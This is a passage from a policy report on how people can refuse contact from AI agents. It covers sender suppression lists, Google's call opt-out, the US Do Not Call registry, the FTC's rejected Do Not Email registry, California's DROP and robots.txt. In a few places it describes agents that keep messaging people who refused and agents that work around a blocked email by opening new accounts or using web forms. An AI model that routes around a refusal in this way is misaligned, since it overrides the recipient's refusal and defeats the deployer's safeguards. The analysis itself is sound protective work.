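2. The program adds an entry with her name, her address, the date and what she refused. Her email signature also gives the address of her podcast, so the program adds that too.
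3. On 3 April, a different instance is looking for podcast hosts. It has never seen her reply. It finds the podcast address on her website and asks the email tool to write to it.
4. The tool finds the second address in her entry and blocks the message. It tells the instance that this person has refused contact, and the instance moves on to the next host.

The explanation in the last step matters because the instance might look for a third address if the tool reported only that the message had failed.

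The second step is the most likely to fail. If her signature hadn't included the podcast address, comparing addresses would have let the April email through. The publisher could block her newspaper's whole domain, but that would stop email to her colleagues and still allow email to her podcast address. It could also match by name, but many people share names, so a person should check name matches before the message goes out.

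The list also needs protection from deletion. AgentMail, another provider of inboxes for agents, lets software delete an entry from its lists with a single command, so an agent should be able to add refusals but not remove them. A new account can also start without the list. Amazon SES, a service for sending bulk email, offers each customer a suppression list, but AWS's *Using the Amazon SES account-level suppression list* says that it applies only to that account. Similarly, agent accounts on Nylas inherit the rules of their own workspace. A publisher that opens a second account has to copy the list or connect both accounts to a central one.

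The check also works only on the channel where it is installed. An agent with a web browser could fill in the contact form on the critic's website or, as Willison pointed out about the AI Village, open a webmail account of its own. It may do this without trying to evade the block, because it treats the error as an obstacle and finds another way to finish the job. The deployer therefore has to remove the other channels or put the same check on all of them, which is fairly easy for an agent that has only an email tool and hard for one with free use of a computer.

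### Google's calls to businesses

Google has had an opt-out of this kind for years. Its software phones businesses on behalf of people using Search or Maps, to book appointments, ask about restaurant waiting times or check prices. According to Google's help page, a business, which is not the user and may never have asked for the calls, can opt out by saying something like "Please stop calling my business" during a call or by changing a setting in its Business Profile, the listing that appears in Search and Maps. The page gives no expiry date, so the refusal presumably lasts until the business changes the setting.

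The setting dates from about October 2018. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reported that Google had turned the calls on by default. Businesses that didn't want them therefore had to refuse, but one refusal covers every customer who requests a call through the service. This works because Google places all the calls itself and a Business Profile already connects the business to its phone number, whereas the critic has no such profile with the publisher.

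A business can also refuse in part, by turning off calls from customers while still letting Google check its opening hours, or the reverse. It can reply STOP to texts checking its details. Even after a business opts out, Google may still make occasional manual calls to confirm business information, and the business has to leave a separate voicemail to stop calls that map its automated phone menu.

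New products may widen these gaps. In September 2026 Google began offering Call for Me, which lets its AI model Gemini make entire phone calls for a user. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the early version was for paying subscribers in the US with a Pixel 11 phone. The calls come from the user's own number, according to *Google тестує можливість Gemini телефонувати компаніям замість користувача* (Сизов, 2026). Google's help page describes calls requested through Search and Maps and doesn't mention Call for Me, so it is unclear whether the old opt-out applies. Even within one company, an opt-out list works only if each new product checks it, and a Google setting doesn't stop another company's agent from calling.

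### Could the model provider keep the list?

A list held by a model provider could apply to many deployers at once. When an agent asks a tool to send an email, the model produces the request, usually including the recipient's address. A provider that runs the model on its own computers could check that address against the list before passing the request on. But a deployer's tool might accept "contact 4471" and look up the address itself, so the provider would never see it.

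It would be better for refusers to register directly with the provider, and confirm that they control the address, than for the provider to compile the list from its customers' conversations. Compiling it that way would mean searching correspondence that customers expect to stay confidential, and a blocked message might reveal to one publisher that the critic had turned down another. A refusal kept only in a stored conversation would also be lost when the provider deleted the record. With direct registration, the provider would need to keep the list for as long as the refusals stood, but it wouldn't need to keep anyone's conversations.

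A provider can apply one list to all its customers, as Amazon's email service does. When any customer's message hard-bounces (permanently fails to deliver), the service adds the address to a shared list. It then accepts other customers' messages to that address but doesn't send them, according to AWS's *Amazon SES global suppression list*. An agent would need to be told that its message wasn't sent, or it might record the email as sent and follow up a week later.

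Amazon has been more careful with complaints. AWS's *Amazon SES now supports tenant-level suppression lists* (2026) announced separate lists for brands or clients that share an account, so that a complaint about one need not block messages from another. This makes sense because a complaint may concern only one sender, while a dead address is unreachable for all of them. By the same reasoning, "do not email me again" belongs on the publisher's list. "I want no messages from AI agents" applies to every deployer, and a provider could reasonably enforce it across all its customers.

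There is a good case for providers doing this if people can correct mistakes and withdraw their refusals. Otherwise, a forged entry would cut someone off from every agent on that provider's models. But a deployer can switch to another provider, as MJ Rathbun's did several times, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, is open-weight. When a deployer runs it privately, OpenAI doesn't see the requests, so it can't check them against a list.

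An email service is better placed to check these messages, because it receives the final address whichever model wrote the message. It could keep a shared list of people who refuse agents, much like Amazon's list of addresses that no longer work. It would still have to identify which messages came from agents, and the list would cover only deployers who used that service.

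## What did do-not-call registries achieve, and why?

Since 2003, the United States has had a shared list of people who don't want sales calls. Companies that sell by phone must check it, whichever phone company they use. The list seems to have stopped a great many calls from companies that obey the law, but it has done little about callers who break it.

### One refusal per company

Under the first US rules, people had to ask each company separately not to call. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, then required each telemarketer to keep a list of people who had asked it not to call. These company-specific suppression lists are still required by law, and a company must now act on a request within ten business days.

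Suppose 1,000 companies want to sell something to the same person, and all of them obey this rule. Each one calls, hears the refusal and never calls again. The person still gets 1,000 calls and has to refuse each one. If 50 new companies start up the following year, there will be 50 more calls to refuse. With a shared list, one registration replaces all of these refusals, including the ones to companies that don't exist yet.

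### How the registry works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, created the National Do Not Call Registry by amending its telemarketing rules in January 2003. Registration opened on 27 June. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*, people registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and almost 52 million by the end of September. The system works like this:

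1. A person registers a number for free, either online or by calling a toll-free line from the phone in question.
2. A company that wants to make sales calls downloads the registered numbers by area code. The first five area codes are free. In fiscal year 2021, each further one cost $66, up to $18,044 for the whole country.
3. The company removes those numbers from its own calling list. It has to repeat this at least every 31 days, as the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) explains.
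4. If a company calls anyway, the person can report it to the FTC, which shares the complaint with other law enforcement agencies.

The third step creates a delay. If a company updates its list on 28 February and a person registers on 1 March, the company may not learn of the registration until 31 March.

A registration doesn't expire. The FTC planned to drop each number after five years, but Congress abolished the limit in February 2008, a few months before the first registrations would have lapsed. On 30 September 2025 the registry held 258,515,050 active registrations. In the fiscal year that ended that day, 1,834 organisations paid about $17.7 million for access, an average of roughly $9,650 each, and another 7,182 used only the free area codes.

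The registry covers sales calls, with several exemptions. Charities, political campaigns and survey companies may call registered numbers, and most calls between businesses are also exempt. A company may call people for 18 months after they buy from it or pay it, and for three months after they make an enquiry. A customer can end this exemption by asking the company directly not to call, even if she keeps buying from it, so the old company-specific lists are still useful.

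A large company may have dozens of subsidiaries, and the exemption for existing customers doesn't automatically extend to all of them. The FTC considers whether the customer would be surprised by a call from the subsidiary. The more similar two companies' names and products are, the more likely it is that a purchase from one lets the other call.

Consent is another exemption, and some companies abuse it. The FTC describes "consent farms", websites that offer free prizes or job opportunities and trick visitors into supposedly agreeing to calls from dozens or hundreds of other companies. The FTC says this isn't consent, because people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and it has sued some of the companies involved.

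### What a breach costs

A company that illegally calls a registered number risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per call, but the FTC can't pursue many cases. Between 2003 and 2025 it filed 173 lawsuits, about eight a year, against 570 companies and 449 individuals, and collected nearly $400 million.

Private lawsuits provide some of the enforcement. Under the TCPA, someone who gets more than one illegal sales call from the same company within 12 months can sue for up to $500 per call, or three times that if the company broke the rules knowingly. Few people would go to court over $1,000, but 10,000 people with two calls each could together claim $10 million. The Act also gives a company a defence if it set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls and followed them carefully. A company therefore has a financial reason to check the list and keep records showing that it did.

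These lawsuits are common. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of telemarketing disputes. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a recent proposed class action accusing three law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients. Richards (2026), in *Class action alleges Insurance Supermarket kept calling after stop requests*, reports on another recent suit, which accuses an insurance seller of making AI robocalls to registered numbers. These are allegations, but they show that people can already sue over AI calls under a law written in 1991.

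### Did the calls stop?

The FTC received 2,618,077 complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2025. That was about 26% more than the year before, but the FTC pointed out that it was about 48% fewer than in 2021.

These numbers count complaints about calls people received, so they don't measure how many calls the registry prevented. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 companies obey the law and the other 10 ignore it and call 50 times each. With company-specific lists, the person gets 990 lawful calls and 500 unlawful ones. With a registry, the person gets only the 500 unlawful calls. The registry has prevented about two thirds of the calls, but the person has as many illegal calls to complain about as before.

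The complaints also cover more than breaches of the registry. About 1.6 million concerned robocalls, which the FTC counts as calls that play a recorded message. Sales robocalls are illegal without the recipient's written permission, and the FTC includes complaints about robocalls even if the number isn't registered. It includes complaints about live callers only if the number is registered. There were 802,144 of those, or about three for every 1,000 registered numbers. The FTC doesn't verify what people report, and most people don't report anything. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* puts illegal robocalls at billions a month.

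Changes in technology affected complaints too. Robocall complaints rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in fiscal year 2017, although the registry's basic rules hadn't changed. Internet calling had made it cheap to call from anywhere in the world and easy to display a false number. Complaints then fell to an average of about 92,000 a month in 2024, before rising to 133,000 in 2025. The FTC attributes the long decline partly to its own law enforcement.

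Surveys are more direct evidence. The *Economic Report of the President* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2009) cited one from the registry's first year in which registered people reported that telemarketing calls fell from an average of 30 a month to 6. In a 2007 survey, 77% of registered people reported a large drop. People's memories of how many calls they received are unreliable, and the surveys don't show what would have happened without the registry. But a fall from 30 calls to 6 is too large to put down to faulty memory alone. It also dates from before internet robocalls became widespread, so it is weak evidence of how many calls a registered person gets today.

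Telemarketers may have redirected some of their calls to people who had not registered. If a call centre makes 1,000 calls a week to 100 households, each gets 10. If 60 households register and the centre still makes 1,000 calls, the other 40 get 25 each. Goh, Hui and Png (2015), in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, found that areas with more early registrations also had more later ones, as would be expected if telemarketers turned to unregistered people, who then registered too. The evidence is indirect because it comes from registrations, not counts of calls. People may also have registered because they heard about the registry from their neighbours.

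Call centres divert calls to people who haven't registered because they have a fixed number of staff hours to fill. This effect would probably be weaker with AI agents, because a deployer can have an agent write to 40 people or 100 at almost the same cost. Taking 60 people off a list of 100 therefore gives the deployer little reason to write to the other 40 more often.

### Who is calling?

A refuser can't report or sue a caller she can't identify. To make false numbers harder to use, the FCC required phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks, most of them by June 2021. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the number that will appear on the recipient's screen. The recipient's phone company checks the signature to see whether anyone has altered the number on the way.

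The signature comes with one of three levels of assurance. At level A, the phone company knows the customer and confirms that the customer may use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but can't confirm that the customer may use the number. At level C, it knows only where the call entered its network.

Even level A doesn't show whether the call is lawful, whether the caller has checked the registry, or whether a human or an AI is speaking. A fraudster who rents a number under a false company name can get an A if the phone company doesn't look closely. Consumer groups including the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) warned the FCC that bad actors had already found ways around the procedures. The signature is also lost if any part of the call's route runs through older equipment. In 2025, the FCC proposed rules to close that gap.

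STIR/SHAKEN is most useful for tracing a call back to the phone company that let it onto the network, so that the FCC can act against that company. In 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,300 providers from a database of companies that have certified their efforts against robocalls. Other phone companies must refuse calls from unlisted providers, so removal effectively cuts a provider off from the US network. The FTC has also sued internet phone companies that carried illegal calls, but in March 2024 a judge dismissed one of those cases, ruling that a law protecting online intermediaries covered the provider.

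Better tracing reduces privacy. Bode (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that the FCC plans to make phone companies collect the name, address and government ID number of every new or renewing customer. Sixteen groups have objected. The plan would make it harder to rent a number under a false name, but also harder for anyone to own a phone anonymously.

### AI voices and the need for consent

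In the US, an AI agent that speaks to people on their cellphones generally needs their consent before it calls, even if they never joined the do-not-call registry. The TCPA has long restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial in this sense. The restriction therefore applies even if the agent converses like a person and plays no recording.

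The ruling can still be challenged. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA in private lawsuits, so a defendant could still argue that the Act doesn't cover a conversational AI voice. The rule also faces political pressure. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political groups call cellphones with AI voices without consent. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes the group's president arguing that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update. An FCC spokesperson had said by late October that there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

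France has gone further and requires consent for all sales calls except those to existing customers. From 2016 it ran a registry called Bloctel, to which a company submitted its own calling list and got it back with the registered numbers removed. This was an improvement on the American registry because the company never received the full list of people who had refused. Unwanted calls remained a common grievance, and a law passed in June 2025 introduced the consent requirement from 11 August 2026. People no longer have to register a refusal, but companies willing to ignore Bloctel may also ignore the ban.

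### How far one "stop" reaches

People who have consented to robocalls can withdraw that consent, and the FCC has spent more than two years deciding how much a single "stop" should cover. This is similar to the question of what an AI agent should infer from a refusal.

In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule under which revoking consent once would end all of a caller's robocalls and automated texts that legally require consent. A bank customer who replied "stop" to a payment reminder would also stop getting appointment reminders. Most of the new rules on revocation took effect in April 2025, but the FCC postponed this one by a year, and then until 31 January 2027. The FCC granted the first delay because companies, even with full control of their own records and a legal duty to act, needed time to change their systems so that a "stop" sent to one business unit would reach all the others.

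The rule never took effect. The FCC released an order replacing it on 1 October 2026, and the order came into force on 25 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. A company may now treat a "stop" sent in reply to an informational message as covering only that category of message. For advertising, one "stop" still ends all marketing robocalls and texts from that caller.

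The FCC explains its reasoning in a draft of the order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Someone who is tired of payment reminders probably still wants to know about a power cut, and may not realise that one reply would stop both. Consumer groups supported the change along with banks and utilities, although some wanted companies to offer a way of stopping everything at once. The FCC is now asking for comments on that idea, and on whether a "stop" should also bind a company's affiliates.

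This distinction would suit agents. A critic who tells a publisher's agent to stop asking for reviews should get no more promotional messages from any of the publisher's agents, but she may still want to hear that the publisher has corrected an error about her.

The same order lets a company choose how people must opt out and ignore requests made any other way, as long as it clearly announces the method. The method can be a standard word in a reply, a menu option during the call, or a website or phone number. Businesses had argued that employees had to read unusual requests by hand, and one trade group accused some people of wording theirs obscurely in order to sue. The first argument is much weaker for a deployer of AI agents, because a model that can write a persuasive letter can also recognize "please leave me alone" as an opt-out request.

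### Why it worked for lawful callers, and what agents lack

The registry depends on phone numbers being a good way to identify refusers. A number belongs to one account at a time, and people keep it when they change phone companies. Each month, the FTC's contractor checks for reassigned numbers and removes one only if both the name and the address on the account have changed. Every call has to go to a number, so a company can check its entire list automatically. An AI agent, by contrast, can reach the same person through several addresses and websites, and no single entry covers them all. Email addresses also raise a security problem, which was one reason the FTC rejected a Do Not Email registry in 2004.

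It also helps that the callers are a fairly small and recognisable group. Only 9,725 organisations, including exempt ones, used the registry in fiscal year 2025. Most companies that sell by phone know they are telemarketers, and a fee of a few thousand dollars is a normal business expense for them. A person who tells an agent to find 500 writers and praise their work probably doesn't think of it as telemarketing and wouldn't know there was a list to check. Some deployers also aren't selling anything. The AI Village's agents were sending thanks, and MJ Rathbun was offering free code, so a rule limited to sales would have covered neither.

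The third advantage is that the law holds the seller responsible, whoever makes the call. A call centre has a similar problem to a deployer with many agent instances. Hundreds of employees work from the same list, and the one who calls today doesn't know what somebody told a colleague yesterday. Under the FCC's rules, a do-not-call request binds the company on whose behalf the call is made, regardless of which employee knew about the request and even if the company hired another firm to do the calling. The company therefore has to make sure that the refusal reaches everyone who calls on its behalf. Companies have also had to pay penalties for calling registered people on lists of prospects they bought from others.

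A law could make deployers responsible for their agents in the same way, without anybody having to solve the problem of agent memory. The difficulty would be finding the deployer. Even with a registered refusal and a right to $500, Shambaugh wouldn't have known whom to sue. Do-not-call registries are much less effective when telemarketers use false numbers and nobody can trace them. Agents don't yet have even an equivalent of the phone number, although several proposed agent identifiers are meant to provide one.

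## Could a do-not-contact registry for AI agents work?

In December 2003, within six months of the Do Not Call Registry's opening, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which told the FTC to produce a plan and timetable for an email version and to explain any concerns. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against building one. A registry for AI agents would face many of the same problems, although technology has since eased some of them. California now runs a different kind of registry, for personal data, which has also solved a few.

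### Why the FTC rejected a Do Not Email registry

The FTC interviewed more than 80 people, ordered seven large internet providers to hand over data on spam, and hired three computer scientists. It also asked companies for designs and received three main kinds:

- A registry of individual addresses. People would register an address and confirm it with an emailed code. Marketers would either download the list, as telemarketers do, or submit their own lists and get them back with the registered addresses removed.
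- A registry of domains. The owner of a domain, such as the "ftc.gov" in an FTC employee's address, would refuse on behalf of every address there.
- A forwarding service. People would register individual addresses, and marketers would have to give their messages to an approved service, which would deliver them only to unregistered people. The marketers would never see the registry.

The FTC feared that spammers would use a registry of individual addresses to find people. A telemarketer can dial every possible number, but a spammer who guesses email addresses gets so many bounces that internet providers start blocking the messages. Spammers therefore pay for addresses that work. The FTC calculated that 300 million of them would fetch $3 million even at one cent each. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell all its subscribers not to sign up if marketers received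 the list.

Keeping the list on the FTC's computers wouldn't stop spammers from using it to find working addresses. As the head of an email industry group told the FTC, “you have to tell me who not to mail it to”. If a spammer submits 1,000 guessed addresses and gets 940 back, the 60 missing addresses must be on the registry, so they work. Hashing turns each address into a code that nobody can reverse, but a spammer can still hash the 1,000 guesses and see which codes match. The FTC also considered planting secret addresses that would reveal misuse if they received any email, but a spammer who only tests addresses he already has would never come across them.

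Domain names are public, so a registry of domains would reveal nothing new. But most internet providers already prohibited unsolicited bulk email, and spammers ignored the ban. The FTC also pointed to the United Kingdom, which began requiring consent for marketing emails to individuals in December 2003. Spam made up 54.9% of British email that month and 60.1% the following April. This is weak evidence, because the share had been rising since at least June 2003 and might have risen faster without the law.

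The forwarding service would hide the addresses only from marketers who used it. Filters couldn't distinguish commercial email from other email, so spammers could disguise advertisements as personal messages and send them directly.

All three designs also depended on finding the people who broke the rules. One internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only about 2.6 million to anyone. It learned enough to sue or warn 91 senders, after an average of 133 hours' work on each. Telemarketers were much easier to trace because the phone network had billing records. The FTC concluded that any email registry was "doomed to fail" until the email system could authenticate messages by confirming which domain they came from. Even then, it thought better filtering and law enforcement might make a registry unnecessary.

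Email authentication has improved a great deal since 2004, when the competing standards were still in development and the FTC (2004) announced a summit to discuss them. One of those standards, SPF, lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its email. Another, Yahoo's Domain Keys, developed into DKIM, which adds a digital signature to each message. A later standard, DMARC, lets a domain ask receivers to reject messages that fail these checks, and large mailbox providers now require bulk senders to use all three. It is now much harder to send an email that falsely appears to come from a bank's domain.

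These checks confirm the domain but don't identify the person behind the message. If a deployer gives an agent a new Gmail account, its emails pass, and the recipient learns only that they came through Google. Google may know more about the account holder, but if they gave a false name, that information may not identify them. Authentication also doesn't stop a spammer from testing guessed addresses against a registry.

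### California's single request to every data broker

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who have no direct relationship with them. According to the Governor of California (2026), Californians previously had to ask each broker separately to delete their data. Under a state law, the Delete Act, they can now send one request to all registered brokers through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened DROP to the public on 1 January 2026.

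CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) and the regulations, CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, set out the process:

1. A woman proves that she lives in California through a separate state system. DROP stores only the result.
2. She enters details such as her name, date of birth, email addresses and phone numbers. She can add identifiers for her phone, television and car. DROP hashes all of them.
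3. Since 1 August 2026, each broker has had to download new requests at least every 45 days. It puts its own records into a standard form, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez", then hashes them and looks for matches.
4. If the broker finds her, it deletes her data, including anything it has inferred about her, and tells its contractors to do the same. It then reports back to DROP. She may wait up to 90 days to see the result.
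5. If the broker doesn't find her, it keeps her hashed request and checks newly collected records against it before selling them.

The fifth step makes the request last, so a broker that has no record of her today must still honour it if it buys a file about her next year.

A broker that fails to process requests risks a penalty of $200 per request per day, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*. Ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could cost $6 million. Brokers also have to register, and can be fined $200 for each day that false details stay in the register, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). California had brought more than a dozen cases against brokers by August 2026. In one, a Virginia company agreed to honour DROP requests and pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory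 Heat On Data Brokers*.

Lexie White, in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, reported that 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests in the first week of August. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of these people, 99% had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. Few people know which brokers have their data, so without DROP each person would have had to write to all 650 or so, for a total of more than 350 million letters.

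These early results are good, but they come from the brokers' own reports, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. They also measure deletions rather than whether people receive fewer unwanted messages. Brokers may keep publicly available information, and an agent can find an address without using a broker at all. The AI Village's agent got Rob Pike's address from a code change on GitHub, so a DROP request wouldn't have stopped its email.

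### What an agent registry would contain

A registry for agents would need to cover several kinds of refuser. The table gives one possible design.

| What the refuser lists | How the refuser proves control | Could the list be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Enters an emailed code | No |
| Phone number | Enters a code from a text or call | Preferably not |
| Domain | Adds a code to the domain's public settings | Yes |
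| Code repository | Adds a file using an administrator's account | Yes |
| Name | Shows an identity document | No |

Domains and public repositories are easy for a registry to handle because their names are already public, so it could publish their refusals. A domain owner might not need a central list. Some of the people the FTC consulted suggested putting the refusal in the domain's own public records, which an email server already has to look up to find out where to deliver a message.

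Names are the least useful entries. DROP matches a name only in combination with a date of birth and postcode, or with a car's identification number. An agent that has found a critic's website rarely knows any of these other details.

Each entry should link all of a person's identifiers, including old addresses that still appear in public code. It should also record what the person refuses, such as all messages from agents or only promotional ones.

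The registry would need an exception for people the refuser already deals with, and DROP's regulations contain a useful definition of a "direct relationship". A person has one with a business only if she intentionally dealt with it to get its products or services, or information about them. Exercising a privacy right doesn't count. A similar definition for agents would close a loophole in rules like the AI Village's, which lets agents email anyone who contacted them first. Guido van Rossum's reply of "Stop." was technically a contact, but it didn't invite another email.

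The sending tool should check the registry immediately before each message. Telemarketers may use a list up to 31 days old and data brokers may use one up to 45 days old, but those limits are too long for an agent that can write to 500 people in an afternoon.

The law could put the duty to check the registry on the deployer, as telemarketing law puts it on the seller, but require email services to do the checking. DROP deals with about 650 brokers, and fewer than 10,000 organisations use the Do Not Call Registry. A registry for agents might eventually have to deal with millions of deployers, because anyone with a laptop can deploy an agent, but there are far fewer email services. This arrangement would resemble the FTC's forwarding service, except that most deployers already send their email through an email service. Those services would still have to know which messages came from agents.

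### How to check the list without revealing it

Hashing gives phone numbers almost no protection. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tries a billion per second can hash them all in ten seconds, and a single modern graphics card is faster than that. Anyone with the hashed list could then match each hash to its phone number.

This appears to be true of DROP's phone list. CalPrivacy's *Working with the data* instructs brokers to apply a public hash function, SHA-256, to the last ten digits of each number. Brokers have to hash their own records the same way, so they can also hash every possible number and compare the results with the list. A slide in CalPrivacy's *Getting ready for deletion request processing* (2026) says that brokers match records “without seeing raw personal data”, but that is true only of brokers who don't try this. The list covers most users.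 NAI (2026), an advertising trade group, reports that 94% of the first 242,000 requests included a phone number.

The risk is tolerable for DROP because the brokers are registered companies and the regulations forbid them to use the data for anything else. An agent registry would have to answer queries from unvetted people. Email addresses are harder to guess than phone numbers, but a spammer with a billion leaked addresses could hash them all in one second.

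A blinded lookup prevents this kind of guessing. The registry scrambles every entry with a secret number, so nobody can test a guess without querying the registry. The sender disguises the address it is looking up. The example below uses very small numbers, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. A real system would use numbers far too large to work out by trial and error.

1. A public formula turns the critic's address into the number 3. The registry's secret is 4, so it computes 3^4 = 81. The remainder is 12, and the registry publishes 12 in its list.
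2. The publisher's email tool wants to check her address. It picks a random number, 5, and computes 3^5 = 243. It sends the remainder, 13, to the registry. The registry can't tell which address this is, because another address with a different random number could also have produced 13.
3. The registry applies its secret to what it received. It computes 13^4 = 28,561 and sends back the remainder, 18.
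4. The tool removes its own random number by raising 18 to the ninth power, which leaves 12. This works because 5 × 9 = 45, and the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so 3^45 leaves the same remainder as 3^1. Only the registry's secret is still applied.
5. The tool finds 12 in the published list and blocks the message.

The publisher could keep the number 5 as a receipt. If the critic complained, the publisher could reveal the number to show that the 13 in the registry's log was a check of her address. Deployers could then prove that they had checked the registry, which is useful if the law gives them a defence for checking.

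Private set intersection extends the idea to whole lists. A publisher with a list of 50 critics sends the registry 50 disguised numbers and learns which of those critics have registered, but nothing about anyone else on the registry. The registry's operator learns only that the publisher checked 50 addresses.

Because every guess now requires a request, the registry can limit how many each account makes. At 10,000 a day, trying all 10 billion phone numbers would take one account about 2,700 years. Someone with 1,000 fake accounts could do it in under three years, so the registry would have to make accounts hard to fake. The limit is much less effective against a spammer who already has a list of likely addresses. With the same 1,000 accounts, the spammer could check a million addresses in less than two and a half hours.

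None of this overcomes the objection the FTC heard in 2004. A registry that lets an honest sender learn that the critic has refused also lets a dishonest one confirm that her address works.

The registry could make that answer less valuable by also refusing some addresses that nobody has registered. Suppose it permanently marks 1% of all possible addresses this way, chosen at random. If a spammer tests a million guesses and 1,000 are real registrations, the registry returns those 1,000 plus about 10,000 decoys, so only one in eleven is real. But agents also couldn't reach 1% of the people who had never refused. That is probably acceptable for unsolicited flattery, but not for a product recall.

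Alternatively, the email service could check the registry without telling the sender the result. This would keep spammers from learning who is listed, but an honest agent wouldn't learn of the refusal either and might try another address. The service could share results with established customers but not with new accounts.

### Mistakes, impostors and deployers who never check

Exact matching misses people whose email address is written differently in two places. Under DROP's specification, brokers leave dots and plus signs in email addresses. Gmail ignores dots, so anna.smith@gmail.com and annasmith@gmail.com reach the same inbox, but their hashes differ. A registry could apply each large provider's rules to an address before hashing it.

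Matching by name has the opposite problem of catching everyone who shares the refuser's name. When one identifier fits several people in a broker's records, DROP requires the broker to stop selling the data of everyone who matches, rather than delete it. An agent registry could also use a milder response for uncertain matches, such as the human check suggested for a publisher's own list.

People may also try to register others against their will. For example, a rival could try to cut a freelance illustrator off from agents that bring her commissions by registering her. Sending a code to her email address prevents this unless the rival can open her inbox. DROP lets a helper assist with a request only after the resident has proved where she lives, and the helper must give a name and email address.

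Domain owners are harder to deal with because they do control the addresses. A university that refuses agents for its whole domain would also refuse on behalf of a researcher who welcomes them. She could register an exception, but the registry would then contain individual addresses again and have to protect them. The FTC wasn't much concerned that a domain owner's refusal could override an individual's wishes, because people who want marketing emails can get them in other ways. The researcher could likewise give agents a different address.

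Stronger proof of identity would prevent more false registrations but deter some people from signing up. Techlore quotes the writer Cory Doctorow complaining that signing up for DROP through the federal service Login.gov is "incredibly invasive", because it involves photographs of identity documents and several selfies. CalPrivacy also lets people prove residency by entering personal information. An agent registry would have less need for either method, because it would be checking who controls an inbox rather than who they are or where they live.

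Scammers may imitate the registry itself, since people who are tired of unwanted messages are an obvious target for a fake opt-out. In early 2004, before the FTC had finished its report, it warned people not to give their email addresses to a website posing as a "National Do Not E-mail Registry".

Hobbyists would be the hardest group to reach, since they may not know that a registry exists. Data brokers can afford DROP's annual fee of $6,000, which will rise to $9,500 in 2027, but small senders would need free, automatic lookups.

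Suppose 200 such people target the same writer, and 180 of them use email services that check the registry. One registration would cut the writer's unwanted emails from 200 to 20. The other 20 might come from deployers who run their own mail servers or have told their agents to pose as people. Some may have chosen their setup because nothing checks it.

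## Can a website refuse agents with robots.txt or its successors?

A website owner can refuse agents by publishing the refusal on the site itself, without the operator, budget and address protection that a registry needs. Owners have done this since 1994 with robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. In July 2025, 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one rule, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025).

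### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose the critic runs her own website and publishes this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /contact/
Allow: /contact/press/
```

GPTBot is a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk. OpenAI uses it to gather material that may go into training its models. A crawler that follows the robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, reads the file in four steps:

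1. Before it requests any page, it requests robots.txt from the top level of the site.
2. It looks for a group of rules under its own name. If there isn't one, it uses the group marked with an asterisk.
3. Within that group, it finds the rules that match the start of the page's address and applies the longest one.
4. It requests the page if that rule allows it or if no rule matches.

The rule naming GPTBot has a single slash, which covers every page, so GPTBot doesn't crawl the site. Any other crawler may read the critic's reviews but not her contact form. It may also read her press page, because the rule allowing that page is longer than the rule barring the rest of the contact section.

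A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If the critic adds a group for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, that bars it only from her drafts, ClaudeBot is then allowed to read her contact form, even if the asterisk group disallows that page.

The refusal lasts because it is stored on the site. An agent instance with no memory of yesterday's visit will find the same file in its next session, as will the deployer's other instances and every other deployer's agents, including ones not yet built. A registry works only if senders check it, whereas an agent visiting the site is already where the refusal is posted.

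Automated visitors may keep a copy of robots.txt for a while, so a new rule may not reach them immediately. OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust.

### What the file leaves out

The critic can't write "no AI agents" in robots.txt, because the format only lets a site name individual crawlers or use an asterisk to cover them all. As *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, an owner who doesn't know that a crawler exists can stop it only by banning every crawler. That would also remove the critic's site from ordinary search engines.

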